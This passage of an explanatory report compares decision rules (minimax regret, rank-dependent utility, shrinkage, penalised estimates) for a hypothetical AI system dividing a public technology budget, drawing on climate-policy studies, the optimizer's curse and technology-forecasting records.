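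Buchak's formula can rank both popular choices first. Suppose 5 million dollars is twice as good as 1 million, and r(p) = p². In the first pair, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1², or about 0.990. In the second pair, the chance of 1 million is worth 0.11², or about 0.012, and the chance of 5 million is worth 0.1² × 2, or 0.02.

Defenders of expected utility object that this gives up independence, which can expose the system to money pumps. As with the median, the system's choices also depend on how it groups them. In the earlier example, each of the three projects has a 40 per cent chance of returning 3, but the alternative to each is now a certain 0.7. With r(p) = p², one project is worth 0.48, so a system that judges them separately takes the 0.7 three times and ends up with 2.1. The three projects together are worth 2.23, so a system that judges them as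 a set prefers the projects.

The natural reply is to judge whole plans and keep to them, as Armstrong proposed for the median, and grouping matters little for a single commitment this large. A more serious limitation is that the formula takes one set of probabilities as given. Somebody has to combine the three forecasts before applying it, and the formula does not account for doubts about the combination.

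### Dividing the budget to limit regret

In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have. In 1951, Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the AI must put everything into one option, its largest regret from the known option is 4.675 − 1.3, or 3.375 dollars per dollar spent, which occurs if forecast A is right. Its largest regret from the speculative option is 1.3 + 0.29, or 1.59, which occurs if forecast C is right. It therefore chooses the speculative option, although it would choose the known one under maxmin expected utility with the same forecasts. Maxmin expected utility depends only on how low the return could be, while minimax regret also treats a missed opportunity as a loss.

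The rule becomes more distinctive if the system can divide the money. Let s be the share that goes to the speculative option. If forecast A is right, the system should have put everything there, and it loses 3.375 on each dollar that it kept in the known option. If forecast C is right, it loses 1.59 on each dollar that it moved. The two regrets are

3.375 × (1 − s) and 1.59 × s.

Raising s reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That gives s = 3.375 ÷ (3.375 + 1.59), or 68 per cent.

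| Share in the speculative option | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Regret if C is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.38 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 25% | 2.53 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 68% | 1.08 | 0.06 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.59 |

The system would put 6.8 billion dollars into the speculative option and 3.2 billion into the known one. Whichever forecast is right, the expected return of this split falls short of the best possible by at most 1.08 dollars per dollar spent, or about 10.8 billion dollars. If the technology turns out to be harmful, the split budget still produces about 23 billion dollars of net damage, compared with 40 billion if all of it had gone into the speculative option.

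Charles Manski, who had earlier proposed choosing by quantiles, worked out the general case. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, considers a planner who knows from experience that an established policy yields W, and knows only that an innovation would yield something between L and U. If W lies between the two, minimax regret gives the innovation the share

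(U − W) ÷ (U − L).

In one of his examples, pupils on a school's usual curriculum complete an average of 2.7 years of high school, out of a possible four. Nobody has tried adding a preparatory summer programme, so the average with it could be anything from 0 to 4. The formula assigns (4 − 2.7) ÷ 4, or 32.5 per cent, of the pupils to the programme and leaves 67.5 per cent on the usual curriculum. Under Hurwicz's rule, a chooser is indifferent between the two options when the weights are 32.5 per cent on the worst case and 67.5 per cent on the best.

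Manski uses an invented disease, x-pox, to explain the appeal of dividing. X-pox kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two drugs cures it, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everybody the same drug saves either the whole population or nobody. If it gives each drug to half the people, it is certain to save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either course, and the case for dividing is stronger if the results can guide later decisions.

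An expected-value maximiser would put the whole budget into the speculative option rather than divide it, because that option has the higher expected value and each extra dollar in it adds the same amount to the expected return. Minimising the average regret, instead of the largest, gives the same allocation. With equal weights on the forecasts, the average regret is 0.53 for the speculative option and 1.18 for the known one. The gap of 0.65 equals the gap between their expected values, because the best return under each forecast is fixed and any increase in the average return therefore lowers the average regret by the same amount. Minimising the average squared regret does divide the budget, with about 82 per cent going to the speculative option, because squaring gives large regrets disproportionate weight. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) develops a justification for dividing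 along these lines.

Maximin and maxmin expected utility would also each put all the money into one option, the known one. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies problems in which even unlimited data would only narrow a treatment's effect to a range. It finds that maximin keeps the status quo in these problems whatever the data show. A common way to eliminate bad rules is to discard any rule if another sometimes does better and never does worse. The paper finds that this eliminates nothing in these problems, so a planner has to choose between rules on other grounds.

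Manski's own argument is about the burden of proof. Regulators often keep an established policy until there is strong evidence for an innovation, so they treat wrongly adopting the innovation as worse than wrongly rejecting it. He sees no intrinsic reason for this asymmetry. There is a reason when people are exposed to a harm they never agreed to, but a principal can account for their complaint by giving harm more weight, without giving up the rule. If each dollar of net harm counts double, the expected values under forecasts A and C fall to 4.475 and −1.09, and the speculative share falls from 68 to 57 per cent.

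### Invented limits and rejected options

Manski's formula needs only two limits, not a full set of probabilities. This is attractive, but it is also a weakness, because the system can put more money into the speculative option when the principal trusts the experts less. If the principal distrusts all three forecasts and computes regret over the outcomes themselves, the speculative option's possible returns run from −4 to 30, and its share rises to (30 − 1.3) ÷ 34, or 84 per cent.

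The share has risen because the figure of 30 now counts in full. Under forecasts A, B and C, its probability of at most 15 per cent limited its influence. A promoter or a critic could therefore change the share without showing that an outcome was likely. The promoter could raise it to 98 per cent by claiming that a large success would return 300 dollars per dollar, and the critic could lower it to 41 per cent by pointing out that the technology might do 40 dollars of damage per dollar.

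Manski answers that planners should use limits they can defend. The stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. The school example meets his standard because nobody can complete fewer than zero or more than four years of a four-year school. A new technology has no such natural ceiling. The forecasts give narrower limits than the list of outcomes, but only by assuming that at least one of the three groups of experts is roughly right.

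Minimax regret also depends on which options are available, including options the system rejects. Suppose the money must go to a single project, and somebody proposes a third one with an expected return of 4 if forecast C is right and −3 if A or B is right.

| Option | Expected value under A | Under B | Under C | Largest regret, two options | Largest regret, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
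| Known | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| Speculative | 4.68 | 1.48 | −0.29 | 1.59 | 4.29 |
| Third project | −3 | −3 | 4 | – | 7.68 |

The third project has by far the largest regret and gets no funding. But if forecast C is right, the best choice in hindsight now returns 4 instead of 1.3, which raises the speculative option's largest regret from 1.59 to 4.29. Adding a project that the system rejects therefore makes it switch from the speculative option to the known one.

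Someone who cares about missed opportunities can defend this, since a new proposal creates a new opportunity to miss. But it is a serious flaw for an AI system with a public budget, because supporters of the known option could submit the third project just to defeat a rival. The principal could close the list of proposals before computing any regrets and exclude proposals that nobody seriously intends to carry out, but it would need to do both before it knew which project the rule would choose.

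Sometimes the money can't usefully be divided. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, makes exceptions for large fixed costs and moral objections to division. A fusion plant that is two-thirds built generates no electricity. A government can divide a research budget for solar geoengineering, but it can't confine the effects of deployment to part of the atmosphere, and Manski makes the same point about carbon emissions. Without division, the system again compares 3.375 with 1.59 and puts the whole budget into the speculative option.

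### The same climate decision under several rules

Climate economists have applied several of these rules to real decisions. In *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015) looked for the best carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world emits between 2010 and 2100. They built alternative accounts of costs, warming and damage from 750 simulations of the cost of cutting emissions, projections based on 38 climate models and 20 estimates of global damage. They then chose a budget by expected utility, by maxmin expected utility and by maximin.

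The carbon budgets that these rules selected differed by between 500 billion and almost 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on other assumptions. This corresponds to a difference in warming of 0.25 to 1°C. The choice of rule mattered as much as the much-debated choice of discount rate. A limit of 2°C was the best policy under some versions of the cautious rules, but apparently never under expected utility.

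Maximin, the most extreme rule, never selected a lenient emissions budget, but it also avoided very strict ones because cutting emissions quickly is ruinously expensive in the worst case. Maxmin expected utility led to significantly stricter budgets than expected utility, mainly because of disagreement about how much damage warming does.

Römer and colleagues calculated what rules between expected utility and the worst case would recommend for cutting emissions. They coupled approximations of 31 climate models to a standard model of the economy. The best date for eliminating industrial emissions ranged from 2050 to 2120, depending on the climate model used. A planner who weighted the models equally and maximised expected utility would choose 2075, while one with the strongest aversion to ambiguity they tried would choose 2060. Aversion had a much weaker effect when they weighted the models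 by how well each had matched past temperatures, because this already gave the hottest projections little weight. In their setting, the evidence behind the weights therefore mattered about as much as the planner's attitude to ambiguity.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied minimax regret to climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They assembled 100 combinations of assumptions about economic growth, climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each combination, then measured how much each policy would lose (its regret) if one of the other combinations turned out to be correct. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a policy that maximises average welfare with equal weight on every combination.

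Emitting too much was a far worse mistake than emitting too little. For an error of about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, the average regret from emitting too much was about four times as high, and the largest regret about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets came mostly from futures in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the most extreme possibility on the list strongly influenced the results, as it did in the running example.

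Part of the thirty-year gap may instead come from the list of candidate policies or from how Rennels and colleagues measured regret. The policy they found with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. If regret and welfare use the same units and weights, minimising average regret should give the same answer as maximising average welfare, for the reason explained above. However, the policy that maximises average welfare was not among their 100 candidates.

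Their list also contained five accounts of the damage from warming but little variety in the cost of cutting emissions, which they acknowledge as a significant limitation. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a publisher's notice about another climate-economy model, reports that aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity or damage raises the optimal level of emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about their cost lowers it. With a wider range of costs on the list, minimax regret might have favoured a date later than 2050.

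## Whether estimates for the speculative option can be trusted

Two principals might refuse the speculative option for different reasons. One believes it would return 1.95 dollars per dollar on average but refuses because of the high chance of failure or the possible harm. This principal disagrees with expected-value maximisers about values. The other thinks the 1.95 estimate is too high, and may share the maximisers' values entirely. The cautious rules described above don't distinguish these two cases, because they respond to unreliable probabilities without correcting them.

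If the figure were certainly right, a principal who uses the median or maximin would still refuse the speculative option, because the median would still be 0 and the worst case −4. A principal who doubted only the figure would accept, so the dispute with that principal is about how estimates go wrong and by how much.

### Why the winning estimate is usually too high

Suppose a system estimates the expected value of several options. Each estimate has some error but is unbiased, meaning its error averages zero. The system then chooses the option with the highest estimate.

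The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for whichever option is truly best. That second estimate is right on average, and the truly best option is worth at least as much as the winner. Writing V for an estimate and μ for a true value, we get

E[V of the winner] ≥ μ of the best option ≥ E[μ of the winner].

On average, the option with the highest estimate is worth less than that estimate, unless the estimation errors are too small to affect the choice. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their basic example, three options are all worth zero and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the system gains nothing by choosing that option.

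The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give these figures for three options whose true values are increasingly far apart.

| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

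Their original paper had put the overestimate at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.

Noisier estimates make the curse worse. Suppose the speculative option is truly worth 1.0 and the other option is worth 1.3, which the system estimates without error. The system picks the wrong option whenever its estimate for the speculative one exceeds 1.3. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens 27 per cent of the time, and in those cases the estimate is 0.6 too high on average. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 44 per cent of the time, and the estimate is 1.8 too high on average.

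In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing between 15 well-studied projects and 15 speculative ones. The two groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative projects. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time, though it usually wasn't the best project. Funding the well-studied project with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the project with the highest estimate overall.

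That result depends on the two groups being equally good. If the speculative projects had varied more in their true value, ignoring them would have meant missing some excellent ones. But the result shows how a system can favour speculative technology without preferring risk, because large errors produce high estimates.

The number of options also matters. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a textbook calculation that with 30 equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by about twice the standard deviation of the errors. In the running example, the AI system compares only two options, but somebody may have picked the speculative one from a longer list. If it had the highest estimate among 30 equally good proposals, and the errors had a standard deviation of 2 dollars, its estimate would be about 4 dollars too high. A principal should therefore ask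 how many proposals were rejected before this one reached the system.

### Adjusting the estimate

The usual remedy is to combine the estimate with what one already knew about similar options. Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote the defence of hits-based giving, argued for this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded.

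Karnofsky begins by comparing two restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 when Karnofsky wrote. Under the same formula, the first restaurant gets 3.97 stars and the second gets 4.70.

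An estimate for a technology doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the likely size of its error instead. The prior is the distribution of true values among comparable technologies, with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate is V, and its error has standard deviation σ. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the adjusted estimate is

wV + (1 − w)m, where w = s² ÷ (s² + σ²).

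Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it moves the estimate towards the prior mean. The adjustment is larger when the estimate's error is large compared with the real differences between technologies.

To apply the formula to the running example, suppose that speculative technologies return 1.0 on average, just earning back their cost. The error in the estimate of 1.95 is harder to judge. If the three groups of experts had made independent mistakes, the differences between their forecasts would imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 for the error in their average. But groups that read the same research probably share some mistakes, which averaging cannot remove, so we can use a larger standard deviation of 2.

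| Spread of true values (s) | Weight on the estimate (w) | Adjusted expected value | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.06 | Known |
| 1 | 20% | 1.19 | Known |
| 1.36 | 32% | 1.30 | Equal |
| 2 | 50% | 1.48 | Speculative |
| 4 | 80% | 1.76 | Speculative |

The known option's estimate hardly changes because its error is small. Two people who maximise expected value and accept the same three forecasts can therefore choose differently if they disagree about how much speculative technologies vary in quality.

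Adjusted estimates avoid the optimizer's curse if the prior and the assumed size of the error are right, because they are then correct on average given everything the system has observed, including which option ranked first. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had asked whether they face the same problem again. If either the prior or the assumed error is wrong, the system corrects too little or too much.

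Shrinkage also limits what a promoter can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the values of actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims a value of X for an action on evidence so weak that the standard error is also X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger claim ends up with the lower value.

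This protection depends on the normal distribution, which treats extreme values as practically impossible. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the chance that a technology has a true expected return of 30 would be about one in 10⁴⁷. Anyone who thinks the Green Revolution was a foreseeably excellent investment would have to reject this prior. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Karnofsky, argued that some problems call for a different distribution. A distribution that allows for rare, exceptional technologies would shrink very high estimates less. The choice of distribution matters less for an estimate of 1.95, which is close to the prior mean.

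Ord also thought the essay confused the rule of maximising expected value with the method of calculating it. He thought Karnofsky had shown only that people should not apply the rule to raw estimates. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the essay and later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, read it differently. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought explicit calculations are so difficult that heuristics and intuition are often more reliable.

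Ord is right that the formula is itself an argument about the number. Amodei's practical point is harder to apply when an AI system makes the decision. Karnofsky preferred an openly stated intuition to a rough formula that leaves out most of what he knew, but he granted that outsiders can check a formula for fairness. Such checks matter a lot when the money is public. titotal points out that a gut feeling is also an estimate with errors, so relying on one instead doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse.

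### Finding a fair comparison

The adjustment needs a reference class, the group of past cases that supplies the prior. Fusion could belong with energy technologies, with large physics projects, or with technologies that had never worked commercially when they received funding. These groups have different averages. If the prior mean were 0.5 instead of 1.0, the adjusted value with a spread of 2 would fall from 1.48 to about 1.23, and the known option would rank higher.

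The spread of cost-effectiveness among charities is even harder to estimate. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, David Barry considered a charity that appeared to save a life for 100 dollars, and assumed that this put it among the best 5 per cent. Saving a life through a typical charity then costs about 4,500 dollars if the middle 95 per cent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about 260 dollars if they differ by a factor of ten. Barry suspected that the assumed spread was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, another organisation that recommended charities.

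The spread of the true values can't be measured directly from a list of estimates, because the estimates also vary through error. Their variance is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. Suppose the estimates for many speculative technologies have a standard deviation of 2.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. The true values then have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the speculative option is the better choice. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.3 instead, the figure for the true values would be about 1.1, and the known option would be better. With only 30 technologies on the list, the difference between 2.5 and 2.3 could easily be due to chance.

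The three groups' errors may also be more correlated than the calculation assumes. Karnofsky puts more weight on a conclusion when several unrelated kinds of analysis support it. If the correlation were above about one half, the error in the groups' average would be about 3, and the known option would win even with a spread of 2.

Some organisations make a rougher correction. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. Adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would partly count the same doubt twice.

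### Penalising uncertain estimates

A system can avoid choosing a prior by subtracting a penalty for imprecision instead. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, propose choosing the division of a budget that maximises

estimated benefit − k × standard error,

where the standard error measures how imprecise the estimate is. They simulate the errors for all possible divisions of the budget together, and set k at the level that the largest standardised error stays below 95 per cent of the time. The winning score is then a floor. The planner can report, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true benefit is at least that high, even though it chose the division after seeing the estimates.

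They tested the rule on American social programmes evaluated in randomised trials. Among programmes for people over 25, choosing the highest estimate would put the entire budget into one employment service. The penalised rule instead funded health insurance for single adults and job training for adults, which had high and much more precise estimates.

In the running example, if we treat the known option's range of 1.2 to 1.4 as a 95 per cent interval, its standard error is about 0.05. The speculative option then scores 1.95 − 2k and the known option 1.3 − 0.05k, so the known option wins once k exceeds about a third. A 95 per cent guarantee requires a k of at least 1.64. With k that high, a system that can divide the money puts less than 1 per cent into the speculative option.

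Shrinkage aims for an estimate that is right on average, while the penalised score is deliberately low. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that when one of the best options has a much more precise estimate than the others, the penalty can tighten the limit on how far the chosen option falls short of the best one. That argument concerns accuracy, but a principal who chooses a large k to guarantee a floor is also expressing a preference for safety, which someone who values every dollar equally need not share.

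The method is also designed for estimates from data with roughly normal errors. Chernozhukov and colleagues leave deep uncertainty to later research. Nobody has run a randomised trial of commercial fusion, so the standard error of 2 is a guess.

### How technology predictions have turned out

Past projects are a better guide to these errors than intuition. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, compares cost overruns across different types of project. On average, solar projects cost 1 per cent more than planned and nuclear power projects 120 per cent more. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of the difference to modularity. A solar farm repeats the same small unit thousands of times, while a nuclear plant is usually a huge, largely custom-built structure.

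If the three forecasts left out a cost overrun of 120 per cent, the 10 billion dollar budget would buy only what the planners expected to get for about 4.5 billion, and the speculative option's expected value would fall from 1.95 to 0.89. An overrun of 1 per cent would barely affect the known option. This comparison supports the view that estimates for solar power are more reliable, although a small, factory-built fusion device might resemble solar panels more than nuclear plants.

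Predictions of a technology's future cost have a different record. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared predictions based on information from earlier years with actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. Some predictions came from experts. Others extended past trends using either Moore's law, under which costs fall at a steady rate over time, or Wright's law, under which they fall as total production grows.

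The trend-based ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and the trend-based middle estimates were closer to it. In Meng and colleagues' predictions for 2030, the experts' ranges were also generally narrower. But every method underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, so the errors were in the opposite direction from the nuclear overruns.

Solar power shows how large the errors can be. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 per cent a year, and none was as high as 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of about a quarter, but the cost fell by about four-fifths. *Clean technology cost projections*,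 a more recent collection of data, reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

This should make a principal doubt the known option's narrow range, though the option's return may turn out higher than estimated. If its costs were 20 per cent below the prediction, its return would rise from 1.3 to about 1.63, above the speculative option's adjusted value of 1.48.

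Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to work out how wide the range should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes by an average amount each year plus a random shock. They checked the method against historical data on 53 technologies by predicting outcomes that had already happened. In a simplified version where each year's shock is independent, the variance of the prediction error after t years is

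K² × (t + t² ÷ n),

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock and n is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the average trend.

Suppose the typical shock is 10 per cent and there are 20 years of data. After one year, the cost is typically within about 11 per cent of the prediction. After ten years, the typical error is a factor of nearly 1.5 in either direction, or about 1.7 if there are only five years of data. The known option's range of 1.2 to 1.4 is within 8 per cent of its midpoint. That range is plausible for solar farms built at today's prices, but it is too narrow for a programme that buys panels over the next decade.

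A first fusion plant has no past data, so n is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. The method with the better record is therefore unavailable for the speculative option. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains that expert judgement is often the only source for emerging technologies. But *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts are often seriously overconfident, with actual results falling outside their ranges too often.

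Using more than one trend-based method helps less than one might hope. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and that the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. For a young technology, the choice of formula can matter a great deal. *The structure of technological learning* examined electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, and found that different reasonable assumptions about how experience spreads between designs and regions produced materially different cost projections, even with the same assumed learning rate.

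A more promising approach is to ask experts about things they can judge well. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed. The researchers then matched those ratings to the rates at which the costs of similar technologies had fallen. In tests on three solar and wind technologies, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

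All of this evidence concerns the price of technologies that work. Long cost records exist only for technologies that people kept building, so the ones that failed early are mostly missing. A good prediction of how quickly fusion plants would get cheaper doesn't help us estimate the 60 per cent chance that the first one fails, or whether solar geoengineering would disrupt rainfall. In *Making clean energy investments more successful* (Chandler, 2025), Gregory Nemet, who studies energy policy, says that researchers can't accurately forecast individual technologies, but that a combination of methods can still make public money go much further. That is more encouraging for a funder with many projects than for one that puts everything into a single technology.

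### Whether an AI system would predict better

AI systems have become good at some kinds of forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares them with people on questions whose answers are not yet known. Its main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

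In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best AI system on the test. Both scores adjust for question difficulty. If AI systems kept improving at the same rate, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

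Even a system that matched superforecasters might be badly wrong about the speculative option, because the Brier score barely penalises small errors in low probabilities. As shown earlier, the choice switches to the known option if the chance of a large success is below about 4.8 per cent, rather than the estimated 7. Estimating 7 per cent when the true chance is 4.8 worsens a system's expected score on that question by only about 0.0005. That is about a fortieth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, but the error is enough to send 10 billion dollars to the wrong option.

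One could test the system's small probabilities by checking how often events it rates at 7 per cent happen. It would take about 550 such events to distinguish 7 per cent from 4.8 per cent with reasonable confidence. Questions about next month's prices or elections can supply that many, but they resemble earlier questions and give a forecaster quick feedback. Accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence of accuracy about a technology that has no close precedent and may take 30 years to succeed or fail.

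In *Navigating more or less*, an essay on how companies might use AI to allocate resources, Levinthal (2025) makes a similar distinction. He thinks predictive AI is best suited to shifting money between existing activities, where data is plentiful and past measures of success probably still apply. What the system learned from history may not be a useful guide to new activities. Levinthal adds that people also struggle to extrapolate from experience to very different conditions, so a human committee would not necessarily do better.

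He argues that a new venture's success also depends partly on the commitment of the people who carry it out. A system that holds 10 billion dollars for fusion will change the odds of fusion when it decides whether to spend the money. It should therefore forecast what would happen if it provided the money, and a record of predicting events it couldn't influence doesn't show that it can do this.

An AI system could also make the optimizer's curse worse, because it can assess 1,000 proposals as easily as a committee assesses ten. If all 1,000 proposals were equally good and each estimate had an independent error of 2 dollars, the highest estimate would be about 6.5 dollars too high. Forecasts A, B and C wouldn't be independent if they came from three runs of the same system, because the runs would share whatever the system had learned wrongly.

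The system could help with the adjustment by searching old funding records for failed technologies, assembling several reference classes, and showing the principal how the choice depends on which class is used. It could also record each estimate before the money is spent and compare it with the result, to learn over time how large its errors are. The principal would still have to choose a prior for the first large decision without that record.

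### Outcomes missing from the reference class

A reference class can account for some problems that nobody foresaw. The nuclear overruns include the effects of such problems, so using the average overrun allows for similar ones. This works only for problems common enough to have occurred among the past cases.

The 2 per cent chance of severe damage that all three forecasts omit is harder to estimate. If 30 comparable technologies had each carried the same independent risk, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that none had caused such damage, which would make the class look safe. Solar geoengineering may have no comparable cases, because nobody has deliberately altered the whole atmosphere.

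Shrinkage can't correct for omitting the disaster. Including it would lower the speculative option's estimate by 0.8, and would lower the prior mean by the same amount if similar technologies carry the same hidden risk. In that case, any weighted average of the two is also 0.8 too high. With a spread of 2, the system would calculate an adjusted value of 1.48 instead of the correct 0.68, and would choose the speculative option.

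## Whether the money must be committed at once

So far, the AI system has put all 10 billion dollars into one option in a single decision, except under minimax regret, which recommends a split. Few principals are that constrained. A government can fund many projects, or pay for a small trial and wait for the result. Either course changes what several of the rules recommend, even if attitudes to risk stay the same.

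### Fifty projects instead of one

Suppose the system divides the budget equally between fifty speculative projects, at 200 million dollars each. Each project has the odds in the equal-weight average, and the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance of two or fewer large successes is 31 per cent and the chance of three or fewer is 53 per cent, so the median number of large successes is three. Three large successes alone return 90 dollars for every 50 spent, or 1.8 per dollar. With the modest successes and the harms included, the median total return is about 1.85 per dollar.

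A system using the median rule would therefore switch to the speculative projects, as it did earlier with 100 of them. A system using the 10 per cent quantile would not, because that quantile is only about 0.56. A system using maximin would not switch either, because all fifty projects could still do harm, although the chance of that is less than one in 10⁴⁶.

Independence is a strong assumption, because fifty fusion designs would depend on much of the same physics and sell into the same electricity market. If one forecast applies to all of them and nobody knows which, spreading the money averages out the luck of individual projects but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about which forecast is right. As the number of projects grows, the return tends towards 4.68 if forecast A is right, 1.48 if B is right and −0.29 if C is right.

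| | One project | Fifty independent projects | Very many projects sharing one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Median return | 0 | 1.85 | 1.48 |
| Chance of beating the known option | 28% | 70% | 67% |
| Chance of net harm overall | 12% | 2% | 33% |

If the projects share a forecast, spreading the money makes overall harm more likely, because a spread budget is certain to do harm overall if forecast C is right. The projects' maxmin expected utility is −0.29 however many there are. A principal who wants the protection shown in the middle column needs projects in unrelated fields, where the experts are less likely to have made the same mistake.

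Even if the fifty projects are independent, about six would do harm on average, and the chance that none would is about 0.2 per cent. The total gains would probably outweigh the damage, but people who never agreed to the gamble could still object. Spreading the money is also dangerous if a small project can do as much damage as a large one. If each project had the 2 per cent chance of severe damage that the forecasts omit, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the fifty caused it.

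Some technologies also need more than 200 million dollars to have any chance of working. If the minimum were 2 billion, the system could fund only five projects. The chance that none was a large success would be 70 per cent, so a system using the median rule would return to the known option.

### Energy research when experts disagree

Public research budgets are usually already split among technologies, so the practical question is how much each should get. In *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023) looked for divisions that hold up across differing expert views and climate models. They considered solar power, nuclear power, electricity from biomass, liquid biofuels and carbon capture, each at low, medium or high funding, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios.

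Three teams had asked experts how research funding would affect the cost and efficiency of these technologies. Three economic models gave different estimates of the damage from warming. Pairing each team's results with each damage model produced nine "beliefs", which play the same role as forecasts A, B and C. For every portfolio and belief, Kanyako and colleagues added up the expected cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage and the cost of the research.

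They then discarded any portfolio if another did at least as well under all nine beliefs and better under at least one. This test, called belief dominance, can be applied without weighting the beliefs or assuming an attitude to risk. With a carbon tax starting at 125 dollars per tonne, only 16 of the 243 portfolios survived, compared with 37 under a 50-dollar tax and 56 under no climate policy. A high tax keeps emissions low, so the disagreement about damage from warming matters less.

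All 16 surviving portfolios under the high tax gave high funding to solar power and electricity from biomass, but nuclear funding varied. One damage model, DICE, favoured high nuclear funding for almost every way of weighting the expert teams, while the other two, PAGE and FUND, almost always favoured a medium level. At the modest warming that the high tax allows, an extra fraction of a degree does the most damage in DICE, so expensive research that cuts emissions is worth more in that model. High funding for nuclear research costs about 178 million dollars a year, compared with 33 million for solar and 17 million for biomass electricity. These lower costs may partly explain the agreement on solar and biomass.

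Kanyako and colleagues also applied several of the rules in this report's running example to the surviving portfolios. Based on the costs in an earlier version, *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2022), a planner who maximised expected utility with equal weights would spend about 113 million dollars a year. One who considered only the worst belief would spend 137 million, and one who minimised the largest regret would spend 317 million. Greater caution led to more research, as it did for most levels of aversion in Barnett and colleagues' results.

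The paper presents this work as a proof of concept. The expert studies date from between 2008 and 2014, some of their forecasts are already out of date, and wind power is not included. Belief dominance also can't choose between the portfolios it doesn't eliminate. In the running example it eliminates neither option, because the speculative option is better under A and B and the known option is better under C. Because each funding level stays constant for 20 years, the planner can't respond to research results.

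### A pilot before the main commitment

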